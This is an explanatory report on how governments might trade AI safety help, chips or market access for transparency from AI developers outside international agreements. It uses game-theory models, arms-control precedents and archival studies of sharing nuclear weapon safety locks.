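# Safety deals with AI developers outside international agreements: technical assistance in exchange for transparency

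## What a safety deal with an outside AI developer is

In a safety deal with an outside AI developer, a government, an agency or a group of states helps a company make its AI systems safer, or gives it something else it wants, such as chips or access to a market. In return, the company lets others see some of what it builds and how it builds it. The company does not have to join a treaty or sign a code first. The closest precedents come from nuclear arms control, where governments have long had to deal with states that own reactors, missiles or bombs and stay out of the treaties. AI now poses a similar problem because the firms and countries with the most capable models have not agreed on one set of rules, and a model can do harm far from where its developer trained it.

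### Terms

A *standards group* consists of the states, agencies or companies that have accepted the same safety rules, by treaty or pledge. An *outside developer* is an AI developer that has not accepted the group's rules, or that works in a state that has not.

Whether a company is outside therefore depends on which rules are meant. In September 2026, six American companies signed a four-point plan at the White House that rests on outside audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In November, a different set of companies and several governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration on testing advanced models and reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the White House plan, and Microsoft signed only the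 Paris Call.

Even a single group's membership can be hard to establish. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news agency report. New signatories may account for the extra countries, but not for the missing firm.

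*Technical assistance* is know-how, equipment, training, testing or money that lets an outsider meet a standard. For an AI developer, it might be a set of tests for dangerous skills, or advice on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Some of this help can be given in a document, but some of it is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Sharing that knowledge requires visits and joint work.

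A *transparency commitment* is a promise to disclose information or allow checks, for example by publishing test results, reporting incidents or admitting evaluators. Who gets access matters, because a developer can be open only to a government, and the terms of that openness can themselves be secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month. A company outside such a framework cannot easily judge what it would be agreeing to.

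### Three kinds of outsider

Some companies hold back from a code that their own government supports. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among major US developers. But Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that Meta hoped to sign soon, so "refused" would be too strong a word. In September, Meta signed the separate White House plan. A company may stay outside for a few months while it negotiates terms. Its own government can also press it with laws, contracts and publicity, so a foreign standards group would probably have little to add.

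Other companies operate in a state that is outside the agreement. China has not signed the Paris Call, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, two of its best-known AI developers, appears among the signatories. The United States has not signed either, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed on their own account, so companies can join even when their state has not. It is doubtful that a Chinese company could do the same without Beijing's approval. Companies outside one agreement may still take part in other international forums and be subject to domestic rules. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that both firms were due to brief the Council in September alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine days before that meeting, the Chinese authorities issued the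 third version of their AI safety framework. A deal with a developer in China would have to work alongside those domestic rules.

Other companies are outside an agreement because nobody invited them. They are the hardest to identify, because governments publish the names of signers but seldom the names of those they invited. Microsoft is missing from the White House plan, but we can't tell from the list whether it declined or was never invited. Mistral AI, a French developer that signed the Paris Call, is more likely to have been left out, because the plan came out of a roundtable at the White House and all six signers are American. This is an inference from the list, not a reported fact. For an uninvited company, a place in joint testing might be enough to count as an offer, even without a vote on the rules.

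### The parts of a deal

Suppose a group of government safety institutes gives a developer a private set of tests for dangerous biological skills and sends two engineers for a month to help run them. In return, the developer agrees to share the scores before each release and to report serious incidents within a week. An evaluator both sides accept reruns a sample of the tests on the developer's own machines. If the scores prove false, the institutes withdraw the engineers and stop updating the tests. Any such deal needs the same four parts: something offered, something asked in return, a way to check compliance, and a consequence for breach.

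The offer has to meet the *participation condition*, which requires that an outsider be better off accepting the deal than refusing it. The offer also has to be something the group can withhold. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use the economists' distinction between a public good, which nobody can keep others from using, and a club good, which many can share but whose owners can exclude others. Published safety research is close to a public good. It may do a great deal for safety, but a developer can read it without promising anything, so offering it gives the group little bargaining power. Engineers' time, unpublished tests and chips give the group more, because it can withhold them.

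*Conditionality* means making help depend on a stated act by the recipient, before or after the help arrives. If engineers help first, the developer can learn what they know and then withhold its scores. But a developer that shares its scores first has revealed its weaknesses with only a promise of help in return. Exchanging help and scores in instalments limits what either side can lose at one time.

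Checking is difficult because a developer will not open its whole business to people who may talk to its competitors. *Managed access* addresses this by setting inspection rules that let the inspector check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets. In the invented example, the evaluator works on the developer's machines and never holds a copy of the weights. The check and the penalty together must satisfy the *compliance condition*, which is that a party already in the deal is better off keeping it than cheating. If the penalty is losing the help, the condition holds only while the developer still wants that help.

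The AI pledges of 2026 mostly contain one or two of these parts. Under the White House plan, the six companies must hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the plan, which President Trump called "morally binding". At most, the companies receive an implicit benefit, which is that a voluntary plan takes the place of federal legislation.

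### Sanctions, membership and aid

A sanction takes something away until the target changes course, whereas a deal gives the developer something it would not otherwise have. The distinction depends on the starting point used for comparison. If a government bars chip exports to a company and later offers to lift the ban in exchange for inspections, the company may reasonably see the offer as part of the sanction.

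Full members of a group take on all of its obligations and usually have a say in changing them, while a deal commits the developer only to the acts it names. *Adherence without membership* falls between the two and means following a group's rules without having a seat or vote in it.

Unconditional aid is help for which the giver requires nothing in return. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasts a Chinese offer of free AI with talks among the G7 countries about opening American models to "trusted partners". The G7 idea is closer to a deal, provided that partners can earn trust by doing something specified. Unconditional safety help may well make an outside developer's systems safer, and it requires no negotiation. But the giver has no right to find out what the developer does afterwards, and the help can backfire through *risk compensation*, in which people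 take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. For example, a developer with better filters might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. A deal carries the same risk, but its disclosure terms give the group some chance of noticing.

### Karnofsky's scenario

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of the idea in a thought experiment. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, imagined a leading AI company called "Magma" that expects to be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly, within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before a rival is likely to deploy anything comparable. Its own system may pursue goals that nobody intended if it moves too fast, but a less careful company may get there first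 if it waits. The thought experiment also includes "IAIA", a hypothetical international AI agency whose name plays on that of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body.

As a nonprofit, IAIA has no legal powers and can monitor AI projects only with the companies' permission and help, so it needs to offer something in return. Karnofsky suggested endorsements that help a company recruit staff or obtain resources; for example, the big suppliers of computing power might favour endorsed firms. The agency would also run training, pass on lessons from one company to another and look for bargains between them. Later in the scenario, once Magma has systems that are both powerful and safe, states might receive technical assistance in exchange for transparency. They would get access to Magma's products only if they let IAIA monitor AI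 projects on their territory and, if necessary, shut them down.

Magma also makes deals directly with competitors, ranging from limited information sharing to a merger. A rival that owns shares in Magma has less reason to race against it. In 2022, the companies disagreed widely about which of them would matter in the end, so Karnofsky expected such deals to become easier once one company was clearly ahead.

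The hardest part of the scheme is deciding what to tell whom. Karnofsky wanted Magma and IAIA to spread knowledge that mainly makes AI safer, and to be careful with knowledge that speeds up other developers. But he expected the two to overlap often, because knowing how to avoid misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is partly knowing how to build powerful AI. Evidence of how dangerous systems are is also evidence of how capable they have become. Blomquist and colleagues describe the same overlap and add that some safety measures cannot be used without advanced capabilities. *Capability spillover* is the extent to which safety help also makes the recipient's systems more powerful, and it varies considerably with the kind of help. Karnofsky's answer was to share dual-use knowledge selectively, with cautious developers but not with the public.

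Karnofsky left open how to tell which developers are cautious. This matters especially for outside developers because the company whose systems most need fixing may have the least caution to show. A transparency commitment partly solves this problem, since a developer can earn help by allowing inspection. The scenario is also more optimistic than reality in assuming that Magma and IAIA both mean well and trust each other's intentions. Consent in the scenario is not entirely free, because governments suppress dangerous projects if everything else fails, by threat of force if necessary. A developer that knows this has to consider that refusing a deal could lead to suppression.

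*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a 2025 plan, includes exporting safety research to other developers and sharing the benefits of AI, possibly under a nonproliferation agreement. It also gives a selfish reason to help competitors with security. Thieves can steal AI from whichever leading company has the weakest defences, so a security measure is most useful when all the leading companies adopt it.

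### The nuclear background

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection, and the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it. Under the treaty they are still non-nuclear-weapon states, which the five may not help to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so even advice on preventing accidents with a bomb raises a legal question.

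The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, was founded in 1957, before the NPT, to promote civil nuclear energy and check that it stays civil. *Safeguards* are the accounting and inspection the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. (AI companies use the word differently, for the filters on their models.) A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. A state outside the treaty can accept them for particular sites, as India, Israel and Pakistan have done, often because a foreign supplier insisted. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, with managed access where a site holds secrets. The agency has little power to punish. Its board can suspend assistance and report a breach to the UN Security Council, but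 governments decide what to do after that.

Export controls apply to sellers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Its members agree on guidelines for nuclear exports, and since 1992 their general rule has been to supply reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries announced in 1987, sets similar guidelines for rockets and drones, and is strictest about those that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Neither group is based on a treaty. Members decide by consensus, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export law, so a government can adopt them without joining, and several have.

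### Kinds of evidence

Few deals with AI developers have been completed, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, and no single kind of it can settle whether such deals work. Formal models show what a developer would have to gain or fear for accepting a deal to make sense, but not whether real developers are in that position. Archives on whether to share nuclear weapon safety with rivals give evidence of real decision-makers' motives because they record what officials worried about in private, though they cover only a handful of cases and governments have not opened all the files. Case histories of states that took on export or inspection rules without joining a group can trace which offers preceded which changes in behaviour, but what those states would have done without the offers remains a matter of judgement.

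Audits of aid for weapons security and reactor safety can show whether the equipment arrived, whether it worked, and whether anyone maintained it after the money stopped. Statistical studies cover many countries and can test whether help is associated with better or worse conduct, but states that receive help differ from those that do not, often in the very respects under study. Nuclear history is little help with the technical question of which AI safety methods can be shared with a competitor without doing much to improve its AI capabilities. The record of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence of what developers will promise and what governments will offer, but it is short. The first deadlines under the White House plan do not fall until 31 December 2026.

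## Models of why a developer would accept or refuse

A developer has to decide whether to accept a deal and, once inside, whether to keep it. The participation condition and the compliance condition each fit on one line. The developer accepts if

B + S + P ≥ C + L + rF

and keeps its word if

(q − r)F ≥ G

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | Benefits the group offers, such as chips, engineers' time or market access |
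| S | Accident losses the developer itself avoids thanks to the safety help |
| P | Cost of staying outside, such as lost customers or restricted supplies |
| C | Cost of compliance, such as extra staff and delayed releases |
| L | Loss from disclosure, when rivals or governments learn something useful |
| F | Penalty for breaking the deal |
| r | False-alarm rate: the chance that an honest developer suffers the penalty |
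| q | Detection rate: the chance that a cheating developer suffers it |
| G | Gain from cheating, after the cost of hiding it |

An honest developer that joins the deal may be penalized by mistake. If the penalty is F and the probability of this mistake is r, its expected penalty is rF. A developer that cheats gains G but has an expected penalty of qF, where q is the probability that it is penalized. Honesty is at least as good as cheating for the developer if (q − r)F ≥ G, which is the compliance condition. If inspectors accuse honest and dishonest developers equally often, q equals r and no penalty, however large, deters cheating.

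S covers only the losses that would fall on the developer, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Neither line includes harm to anyone else, so a group may have to offer something extra to get safety that the developer would not provide on its own.

### A worked example

The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Let B = 30, S = 10, P = 10, C = 30, L = 15, G = 30 and q = 0.5. Joining brings the developer 50 and costs it 45 before any false alarms, for a margin of 5.

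Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time. The developer will accept a penalty of up to 100, because 5% of 100 equals its margin of 5. Deterring cheating takes a penalty of at least about 67, because 0.45 times 67 is about 30. Any penalty from about 67 to 100 therefore deters cheating and is acceptable to an honest developer.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, no penalty works, because the honest developer refuses any penalty above 50 and deterrence requires at least 75. If instead the loss from disclosure rises from 15 to 35, the developer refuses even when the penalty is zero, because joining still costs it 65.

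The margin, M, is B + S + P − C − L. In general, when M is positive, a workable penalty exists only if r/q is at most M/(M + G). In the example that limit is 5/35, so the false-alarm rate can be at most one-seventh of the detection rate. This limit doesn't depend on F, so a group with inaccurate checks can't make up for them with heavier fines. It can make up for them by protecting secrets better. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, cutting L from 15 to 10 would make penalties from 75 to 100 workable. Raising the detection rate to 0.9 instead would make penalties from 37.5 to 50 workable.

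Ending the deal is a weak penalty when the developer's benefits only slightly exceed its costs. Suppose the benefits and costs in the example recur every year, while the gain from cheating comes once. An expelled developer loses benefits worth 50 a year but saves 45 on compliance and disclosure, so it loses at most 5 a year overall. It would have to be excluded for more than 13 years to lose 67. A group that offers just enough to bring a developer in therefore has little to take away, and needs either a more generous deal or a separate penalty, such as a deposit the developer forfeits.

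### Races and information

The two conditions treat the rest of the industry as fixed, but the value of secrecy and the harm from delay both depend on competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that competition as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

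The authors solved the game for three states of knowledge. Putting two teams and μ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams are ignorant of capabilities. When capabilities are public, the top team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 10% if the top team's lead is 0.9 and 90% if its lead is 0.1. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows it is well ahead has no reason to skimp on safety.

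This result is a problem for any deal that trades help for transparency, but it concerns knowledge of who is ahead. The teams in the model never see or respond to each other's precautions. A developer could publish how it tests and secures its models while telling rivals little about how strong its next model is. It would be harder to report on dangerous capabilities without revealing this.

A later model, presented in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), is more favorable to openness. In the model, states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information was less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raised the chance of victory. Whether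 AI is such a race is disputed, and a developer that expects a small lead to decide the race has the most to fear from disclosure.

The form of disclosure also matters. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) studies a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn others. A warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may make its next research investment sooner. This reaction hurts advanced laboratories most, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce that reaction. These results favour safety deals in which incident reports go to a government institute before they go to the public. They also imply that L is larger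 for a leading developer than for one well behind.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can end up racing forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this secrecy as a deployment lag, during which others cannot see a firm's internal systems. Disclosure that covers only released models would miss those systems.

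### When safety help leads to more risk

The term S assumes that a developer given safer methods has fewer accidents, but risk compensation can cancel that gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, works out when this happens.

In this model, two states race to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by one each period. A state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. Only a state at level 3 can deploy without risk. A state's payoff falls by e if it loses the race and by 1 if there is a disaster.

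Stafford and colleagues then varied the danger of deploying the strongest version available. In an example with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If each deployment of the strongest version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version they have. Safety help that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead two cautious rivals to deploy their strongest versions, and the overall chance of disaster would jump. Cutting the risk further would lower the overall chance again, because both rivals would already be deploying the strongest versions they have. The model always assumes that the rivals settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, so the effect doesn't depend on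 bad coordination.

When rivals are more hostile to each other, they are already willing to deploy their strongest systems, so making those systems safer is more likely to reduce overall risk. A standards group therefore has less reason to fear risk compensation when helping a bitter rival than a mild one, although the bitter rival will probably be harder to help in every other respect.

Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they would substantially reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Waiting conflicts with trading help for transparency in instalments, because instalments would move the developer slowly through the range where its systems are safe enough to be tempting but still dangerous. A group could avoid this by phasing in the disclosure but delivering each safety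 measure whole, with a commitment from the developer not to release a stronger model because of it.

In the model, the outside developer's behavior also depends on how far behind it is. A laggard with no real chance of winning tends to wait. One that is behind but still capable may gamble if it hates the thought of losing, and would become more careful if it caught up. Help that also improves the capable developer's capabilities could therefore lower the overall risk, but the same help could make a hopeless laggard dangerous. The paper warns against basing a general policy on this and suggests that reducing enmity might work better.

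Some experimental evidence supports the claim about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to continue with it after a round in which both had chosen it. Decisions in a laboratory game are very different from those of a company's board, but the result doesn't depend on players calculating an equilibrium.

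*Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) considers a state that has already defied the nonproliferation regime. It argues that by denying critical materials to new nuclear powers, the regime makes defiant ones more likely to build unsafe arsenals. The United States could keep upholding the regime and hope that the newcomer gives up its weapons, attack it, or assist it. The model also includes the newcomer's decision to arm, which matters because a state that expects help afterwards has one more reason to arm. The equivalent risk for AI is that reliable help for outsiders lowers P, what a developer loses by staying outside.

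### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary paper, models a bargain much closer to a safety deal. A leader and a laggard can each pay for AI research, which brings useful discoveries, occasional failures that harm both, and eventually a transformative AI that gives its inventor a lasting advantage. The laggard agrees to stop its research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both act as they would have without it, which usually means racing.

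The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. The leader knows it will reach transformative AI first. Whether these gains are enough depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the model's numerical cases, both sides keep the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to win. With a lead of three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep the bargain. In a case where losing the final race is less damaging, the bargain fails whatever the lead, because the leader has too little to fear.

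They also compared sharing technology with simply paying the laggard. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind each year, so its threat to resume the race weakens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the threat credible, so it can succeed in some cases where payments fail, though in other cases only payments succeed. Capability spillover is therefore useful as well as dangerous, because help that leaves the recipient able to compete gives the helper a reason to keep its promises.

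In a one-shot race like that of Armstrong and colleagues, nobody can reward or punish what the others reveal, but in a repeated bargain each side can use information about the other to decide whether to keep cooperating. Stafford and Trager found that some bargains can last even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the research costs money and may cause a failure that reveals it. Others can last when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries and expects a transfer at fixed intervals. But a leader whose research has gone badly may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The deal may then end even though nobody broke it, much as a false alarm ends one in the simpler conditions.

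The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been cited as a real case of trading civilian technology for restraint. It is only loosely comparable to a safety deal, since the leading states already had nuclear weapons and the treaty covers many states at once. A developer outside the agreement would also give up less in a safety deal. If it only publishes test results, it keeps its research, so the group offering the deal should be able to get its consent by offering less.

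### Inspection that reveals too much

Raising q was one of the remedies in the worked example, but closer inspection also tends to raise L. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains the scarcity of arms control mainly by this connection.

In one model, a state may secretly arm, and another state decides whether to offer it a settlement or take costly action against it, such as sanctions, war or an arms build-up. The state that could arm can open itself to monitoring. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating but not reveal so much that the inspecting state gains more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. If each small increase in access reveals a great deal, no level of access meets both requirements.

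Coe and Vaynman proved that if inspections exposed nothing valuable near the thing inspected, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make monitoring as thorough as necessary. Mistrust alone therefore can't explain why deals fail. Coe and Vaynman traced several failures to this exposure, including that of the inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war.

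In the worked example, a small increase in exposure can rule out a deal. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 made a deal possible. If the closer inspection also raises the loss from disclosure from 15 to 17, the deal fails again, because the developer will accept a penalty of at most 30 and deterrence requires 37.5. The Coe and Vaynman model is less restrictive here than the two conditions, because its monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state.

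Technologies differ in how much an inspection reveals. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares them by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is embedded in other activities. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

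Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, placed the computing clusters that train advanced AI between those cases. They are hard to hide because they use a great deal of power and thousands of specialised chips. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, and an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how the developer organises its most valuable work. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, added that better analysis makes this worse, because an AI system can infer a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking compliance reports, perhaps years later from stored data. A developer that fears this restricts access, which leaves doubts that opponents of the deal use to demand more access.

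Daley proposed building "filterability" into inspections, so that a developer can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. This is a stricter form of managed access, and Daley conceded that nobody has shown it can work against a determined state. Daley also limited the analysis to cases where both sides want warning of the other's actions. A party that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to accept even discreet monitoring.

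Some researchers would build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which states either stay in an agreement or defect and restart the race. The most stable agreement is the one in which defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning. According to the paper, an agreement based on verification is probably more stable, even though members could break it suddenly, because a defector would find it hard to build a large lead. In the terms used here, that difficulty reduces G, which helps even when inspectors can't improve q. This benefit depends on nobody compromising the verification mechanism.

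### Two designs built on chips

Advanced chips are especially easy to withhold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Withholding chips from those who refuse also raises P, so a group can use chips to change both terms.

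Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes using this leverage to build a coalition of states, probably led by the United States. Members would regulate the safety of frontier AI at home, share the technology's benefits with each other, and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to non-member states. The regulation raises C, which the shared benefits are meant to offset. Limits on what non-members can obtain raise P and protect members from competitors with lower safety costs. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civil nuclear technology.

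The plan is open only to states, however, so an outside developer gets chips only if its government joins. Belfield similarly proposed that a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. For companies, Belfield proposed that a government could refuse to let a developer accumulate large numbers of chips unless the developer submitted to oversight. This could work as a deal with a single firm, provided that a supplier country, rather than the firm's own government, set the terms. The models don't show whether governments have sold chips on such conditions.

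The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetical operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

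These terms make C enormous for a leading developer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly four times the limit. L would also be high, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that verification might leak sensitive information. In return, members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. MIRI added technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer members when it explained how the coalition would treat states that stay out. Non-members would lose access to chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The coalition could also sanction or sabotage any project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence.

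MIRI also set out the objection that companies outside any such coalition can skimp on safety and undercut companies inside it, which then press their own governments not to join. Companies in states that have yet to join will lobby too, because they would profit hugely from pushing closer to superintelligence and would not pay for the damage if it went wrong. In the notation above, a large gain from staying out and a small S make refusal attractive to the firm even when joining would benefit its country.

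MIRI replies that the coalition can take away the profit. Import bans close the members' markets to the cheaper services. Without new chips, an outside developer could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time or run existing models at a competitive cost, and the chips it already owns would wear out or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews related inducements, including a joint research laboratory and a rule that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

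The reply is convincing for a coalition that already contains the United States, China and the main chip-making countries, but much weaker while that coalition is still forming. An import ban by a few small markets costs an outside company little, and denying chips to Chinese developers encourages China to build its own supply. Lobbying also matters most then. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. A standards group with ordinary leverage would have to rely more on B and on keeping L low, and ask for less than a halt.

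### What the models leave out

Every term in the two conditions depends on the developer's own estimate. A company that thinks serious accidents are unlikely will put S near zero, and in the worked example this alone makes it refuse, because its gains from joining would be 40 and its losses 45. The developers most in need of help may therefore be the hardest to recruit, and a group can't use a model to find out how many of them there are. No one knows q and r for AI inspections either, because too few have taken place to count the mistakes.

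Most of the models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. But an AI company's executives, investors and staff may disagree about secrecy, and its government may forbid the deal or insist on it. The Stafford and Trager bargain assumes that a state can stop its firms from doing research, which is a strong assumption for the United States and a significant one even for China.

Many of the results hold only for some input values, and several come from computed examples. They show that safety help can backfire and that a technology-sharing deal can hold without full inspection, but not how often either would happen. *Safety Not Guaranteed* represents the enmity between competitors as a number from 0 to 1, which helps determine whether a modest safety improvement prevents a disaster or makes one more likely. No one has measured that number for two AI companies. Evidence of what officials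 feared when they considered helping a rival has to come from the archives.

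## Archival studies of sharing nuclear weapon safety with rivals

A government with nuclear weapons has a selfish reason to want its rivals' weapons to be safe. A bomb set off by accident or by a rogue officer could start a war that neither side wants, and thieves could use a stolen bomb against anyone. By the early 1960s the United States had technology for preventing such events, and some American officials wanted other nuclear powers to have it too. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why the United States shared it with some countries and withheld it from others.

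Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union from 1961 to 1963, China from 1990 to 1999, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003, and Russia from 1994 to 2007. Ding concluded that a country can share a simple safety measure by explaining the idea or sending equipment. A complex measure depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together closely without revealing how their own weapons work. This is much easier if they already know each other, share a vocabulary and have learned which topics the other side treats as secret. Without such a working relationship, a government will tend to withhold complex help even from a rival whose weapons it wants to be safer.

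### Permissive action links

Much of the study concerns the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a mutinous crew can't use the weapon. The United States developed the locks around 1960, when it was stationing nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962.

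The designer of such a lock has to ensure that the weapon never goes off without permission and always goes off with it, and these two demands conflict. A general who doubts that a locked weapon will work in a war won't want the lock, especially if a rival made it.

The early locks were close to ordinary combination locks. They blocked a mechanism or interrupted a circuit, and a competent engineer who heard the idea could devise one without seeing an American example. Later versions checked a longer code, disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and sat deep inside the warhead's electrical system so that nobody could simply wire around them. If an American engineer helped another country fit one of these, both sides would risk secrets far more valuable than the lock. The engineer would have to learn a good deal about the other country's warhead, and that country would learn something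 about how American warheads arm and perhaps how to defeat their locks.

### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

The Kennedy administration could share the early lock technology by describing it. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Americans also raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a meeting of Pugwash, an informal international network of scientists and public figures working to reduce the risk of war.

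This was the least demanding form of help, since no American engineer had to visit a Soviet weapons plant and the Soviet Union didn't have to admit that its own controls were weak. But the United States got nothing in return, so it had no way to check whether anyone in Moscow acted on the hint. Soviet designers later built their own coded locks, but they had enough reasons to do so without American prompting.

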